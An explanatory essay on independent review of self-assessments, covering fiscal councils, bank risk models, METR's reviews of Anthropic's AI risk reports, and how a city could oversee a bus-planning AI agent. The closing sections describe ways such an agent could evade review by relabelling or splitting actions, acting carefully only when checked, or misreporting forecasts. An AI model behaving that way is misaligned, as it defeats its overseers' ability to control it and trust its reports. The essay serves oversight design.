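Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that euro governments avoided forecasting deficits above the permitted 3% of national output. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a euro government predicted only once that its deficit would exceed the limit two years later, although actual deficits exceeded it more often. Euro governments already over the limit made more optimistic forecasts than other European countries with deficits as large, by about 1.8% of output one year ahead and 2.2% two years ahead.

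Some countries had an independent public body that made its own budget forecast. Among euro governments over the limit, the bias was smaller by 2.7% of output one year ahead, and by 2.8% two years ahead, where such a body existed. The one-year figure is the sum of four estimates from a regression:

0.43 − 1.11 + 0.54 − 2.58 = −2.72

The 0.43 is the difference associated with independent forecasts in a country outside the euro and within the limit. The other three numbers are the additional differences for euro members, countries over the limit, and euro members over the limit. The sum leaves out a term that depends on the size of the deficit. For a country with a 5% deficit, including that term lowers the reduction to about 2.2% one year ahead and 2.3% two years ahead, though the term is estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero.

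In the same regression, the effect was reversed outside the euro. Governments there that were over the limit made forecasts for two years ahead that were about 4.5% of output more optimistic if their country had an independent forecast. Frankel and Schreger could not explain this. The non-euro countries in this part of the data were mainly Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom, so a few bad forecasts could have produced the result.

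At the time, no European Union country had a legal duty to use the independent forecasts. Austria's government had to publicly justify any departure from a research institute's forecasts. If the independent bodies did reduce the bias, they probably did so by making implausible official forecasts embarrassing.

Chile went further by requiring its government to use outside experts' figures. Its budget rule bases spending on the revenue the government would collect if copper prices and economic output were at their normal levels, so whoever sets those levels largely determines how much the government may spend. Panels of experts estimate the long-run copper price and the economy's trend. The finance ministry drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Frankel and Schreger consider this a success. A city could copy it by having a panel set the baseline and the value of a trip.

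Countries that care about honest forecasts may be more likely to create an independent body, and might have made honest forecasts without one. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge this problem. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, found that countries with such councils make more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and comply better with their budget rules. Like the earlier result, this is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, so it has the same problem.

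*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoids the selection problem. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and measured some of the pollution again to check their reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers report more honestly when the party under review neither picks nor pays them. However, the regulator changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than judging a forecast.

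Independent forecasters can still be wrong, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) was about productivity for more than a decade. Governments can also easily remove or ignore them. Hungary set up a fiscal council in 2009, and after the council criticised the budget, a new government cut the council's funding and disbanded its staff. In September 2022 the British government announced the country's largest tax cuts in decades without publishing an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. The price of government bonds fell sharply, and the government soon reversed most of the cuts. Parliament responded in 2024 with a law that lets the OBR publish its own assessment if a government announces very large measures without asking for one, but the OBR still can't stop a budget.

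### Two reviews of forecasting methods

A reviewer who examines the method instead of a single result can improve every later evaluation. In 2015 the US government asked the National Academies, which advise it on science, to examine how it calculated the social cost of carbon. Each of the three models behind the official figure had its own way of predicting the climate, damage and economic growth, so when two models gave different results, it was hard to tell which part caused the difference.

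In *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the National Academies recommended splitting the calculation of the social cost of carbon into four modules: population and the economy, climate, damage, and discounting. Specialists could then examine each module separately and replace it without rebuilding the rest. The committee also wanted the discount rate to depend on economic growth, as in Ramsey's formula, so that a richer future would be discounted at a higher rate than a poorer one. It proposed updating the estimate about every five years.

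The first Trump administration disbanded the working group two months after the report came out. The EPA later followed the report's recommendations in producing its $190 estimate, which the second Trump administration withdrew. The committee had the expertise to repair the method but could not require anyone to use it.

The Bank of England commissioned a review of its forecasting in 2023, after inflation rose to 11% and stayed high for longer than the Bank expected. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, led the review and published it in April 2024. He compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and found that their forecasts had deteriorated in much the same way. The comparison helped distinguish the effects of a shock that hit every forecaster from the Bank's own faults.

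Some of the Bank's software was out of date, and its main model had significant shortcomings. Staff worked around these with repeated manual adjustments, which made it harder to see why a forecast had changed. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including replacing or thoroughly revising the model and examining past errors more systematically. He also recommended that the Bank replace its fan charts, whose shaded bands show the probability of different outcomes, with alternative scenarios.

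The Bank of England committed to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation, and since November 2025 each member of its rate-setting committee has explained their vote in the minutes. Bernanke couldn't compel any of this. The review had an effect because the Bank wanted to improve and had chosen a reviewer it would have been embarrassed to ignore. An operator that mainly wants approval could choose a more agreeable reviewer.

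### Banks that estimate their own risks

Bank supervisors can reject what they review, a power most of these reviewers lacked. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans need more capital. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank may calculate how much capital it needs from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default, once the supervisor has approved its model. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money when its estimates are low.

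In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that moved their loans in stages from older, simpler rules to the banks' own models, so that each bank had loans under both systems at the same time. In a 2016 version of the study, they reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the simpler rules, yet required less capital. The underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it.

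The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. This suggests they knew about the risk and left it out of the estimates they gave the supervisor. A reviewer can similarly check whether an agent's forecasts contradict its actions. If the bus agent forecasts a loss of 300,000 trips but orders fuel and schedules drivers for a loss of 900,000, the second figure is probably closer to what it expects.

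The German supervisor could inspect and reject the models, but the estimates were still too low. A risk model involves many technical choices, and a supervisor who sees only one bank's defence of each choice may find nothing to object to. A simple rule is less precise but gives the bank less to adjust. The equivalent for the bus plan would be a rule that no cut may remove more than a set share of trips, whatever the agent's model predicts.

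Guidance issued by US bank supervisors in 2011 calls a review that works "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are objective, know enough to find a model's limits, and can get it changed. According to the guidance, reviewers need incentives to find faults, which usually requires separating them from the people who build the model and not rewarding them for approving it. They also need the technical competence to understand the model, and influence, which comes from formal authority and managers' support.

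These challengers usually work in a different department of the same bank. That separation may be enough to catch honest mistakes, but it protects less when the whole bank gains from a low estimate, as the German banks did.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies also assess their own risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several assessments by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. These assessments cover whole models rather than single plans, but the reviewer's position is similar to that of someone checking an agent's evaluation of its own plan, because the company holds the evidence, writes the assessment and wants to use the model.

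METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and objected that the sample was small and the answer options too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research also supported it. A reviewer without independent evidence would have had to either trust a weak argument or reject a correct conclusion.

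In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised that rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The reviewers, writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

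Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their reasons matter more here than the rating, because a finding of low risk that depends on the models' limited abilities no longer applies when a more capable model arrives.

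METR's access has varied between reviews. When it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Such a review can catch slips, but Claude is likely to share some errors with the models being assessed because they belong to the same family.

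On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices using its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

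Greater access soon let METR say more. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is defensible, but "about two" would have told readers more.

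METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

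In September, before the new arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR staff. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can warn the public but Anthropic decides whether to keep using the model. The objection about ties is a weaker reason to dismiss METR's findings, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. One possible protection is to review several companies in the same way, as METR began to do in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026),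 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI risk is hard to audit because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that a wider group of people can develop the standards. A bus plan is easier to audit because the agent can state how many trips it expects and the city can count them.

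### What the rules require

Few rules require AI developers to get outside evaluations, and they mostly concern models. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. Signing gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

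California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to use any. According to Anthropic, companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves a company considerable freedom to choose the evaluator and the terms.

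None of these three makes anyone review a particular action before an agent takes it. A developer could meet all of them by thoroughly testing the model behind the bus agent, and the agent could still close the routes the next day without any check. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does have one narrow rule about individual decisions. If a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, the user generally may not act on the match until two qualified people have each confirmed it. Both may work for the organisation that runs the system, so the rule doesn't require independent review.

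### When agents act too often to review

Reviewing every action thoroughly is impractical. Suppose the bus agent takes 10,000 actions a year, from moving a departure to closing a route, and a full review of each takes 40 hours. Reviewing them all would take 400,000 hours a year, the work of about 230 full-time employees. The city could instead sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily it could undo them.

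| Actions a year | Example | Check | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Closing a route for good, selling buses | Full review before the action, 40 hours each | 400 |
| 190 | Diverting a route for a month | Short review before the action, 4 hours each | 760 |
| 9,800 | Moving a departure by five minutes | One-hour check afterwards of a random 2% | 196 |

This comes to 1,356 hours, less than one person's working year. To decide where the line between the groups should be, the city can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. A review is worthwhile if

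p × c × L > cost of the review + cost of the delay

where p is the chance that the plan is harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer notices, and L is the loss if the plan goes ahead.

Suppose p is 10%, c is 50%, and a full review costs $4,000. A bad timetable change loses $500 a week until the city reverses it after four weeks, so L is $2,000 and a review saves $100 on average. A bad route closure loses $0.5 million a year for perhaps ten years, so L is $5 million and a review saves $250,000 on average. If the closure is in fact a good plan, a four-week review also delays a gain of $2.5 million a year, which costs about $190,000. The review is still worthwhile, but nearly all of its cost comes from waiting. A city that wants to save money on reviews should therefore try starting them earlier before it considers cutting the reviewers' hours.

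Sorting actions into categories works only if someone other than the agent does it. An agent could get a quicker decision by calling a closure a diversion, or by splitting it into 30 small changes that each count as routine. To prevent this, the city can define the categories in advance by type of action rather than predicted harm, and add up related changes over the year. Some mistakes will remain, because an action that looks routine, such as deleting old logs, can turn out to be impossible to undo.

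For some actions, the city can use fixed permissions that no forecast can override. The agent's account might allow it to move a departure by up to ten minutes, but not to close a route, sell a bus or delete a record. Unlike a predictive gate, these permissions block a forbidden action however good the agent's case is and however often it asks. Software that the agent can't change has to enforce them.

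Fixed permissions also block good actions. If a road floods at night and nobody answers the phone, an agent without permission to suspend a route will keep sending buses into the water. The city could let the agent suspend any route for up to 24 hours, with a limit on how often, but the city would have to anticipate the flood. Each exception also makes the list of permissions longer and harder to check. If the limits get in the way too often, staff will be tempted to give the agent broader permissions to save time.

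The remaining actions are too numerous for either method, so reviewers check a random sample afterwards. If they sample a share s of the actions and recognise a faulty one with probability d, the chance that they catch at least one of k faulty actions is

1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ

If reviewers check a 2% sample of actions and recognise every fault, they have a 64% chance of catching a mistake the agent makes 50 times, but only a 2% chance of catching one it makes once. If they recognise only half of the faults, the chance of catching the repeated mistake falls to about 40%. Sampling is therefore good for finding habitual mistakes but not rare disasters. Even if reviewers would notice every fault, a clean sample of 196 actions is, by the 3/n rule, consistent with a fault rate of up to 1.5%, or nearly 150 faulty actions a year.

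The city should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't take more care over the actions it expects someone to check. It could also have a second AI model screen all 9,800 actions cheaply. Human reviewers should still take part of their sample from the actions the second model approved, because models share many errors. Both kinds of review find harm only after it has happened, so the city should rely on sampling only for actions whose damage it can bear and repair.
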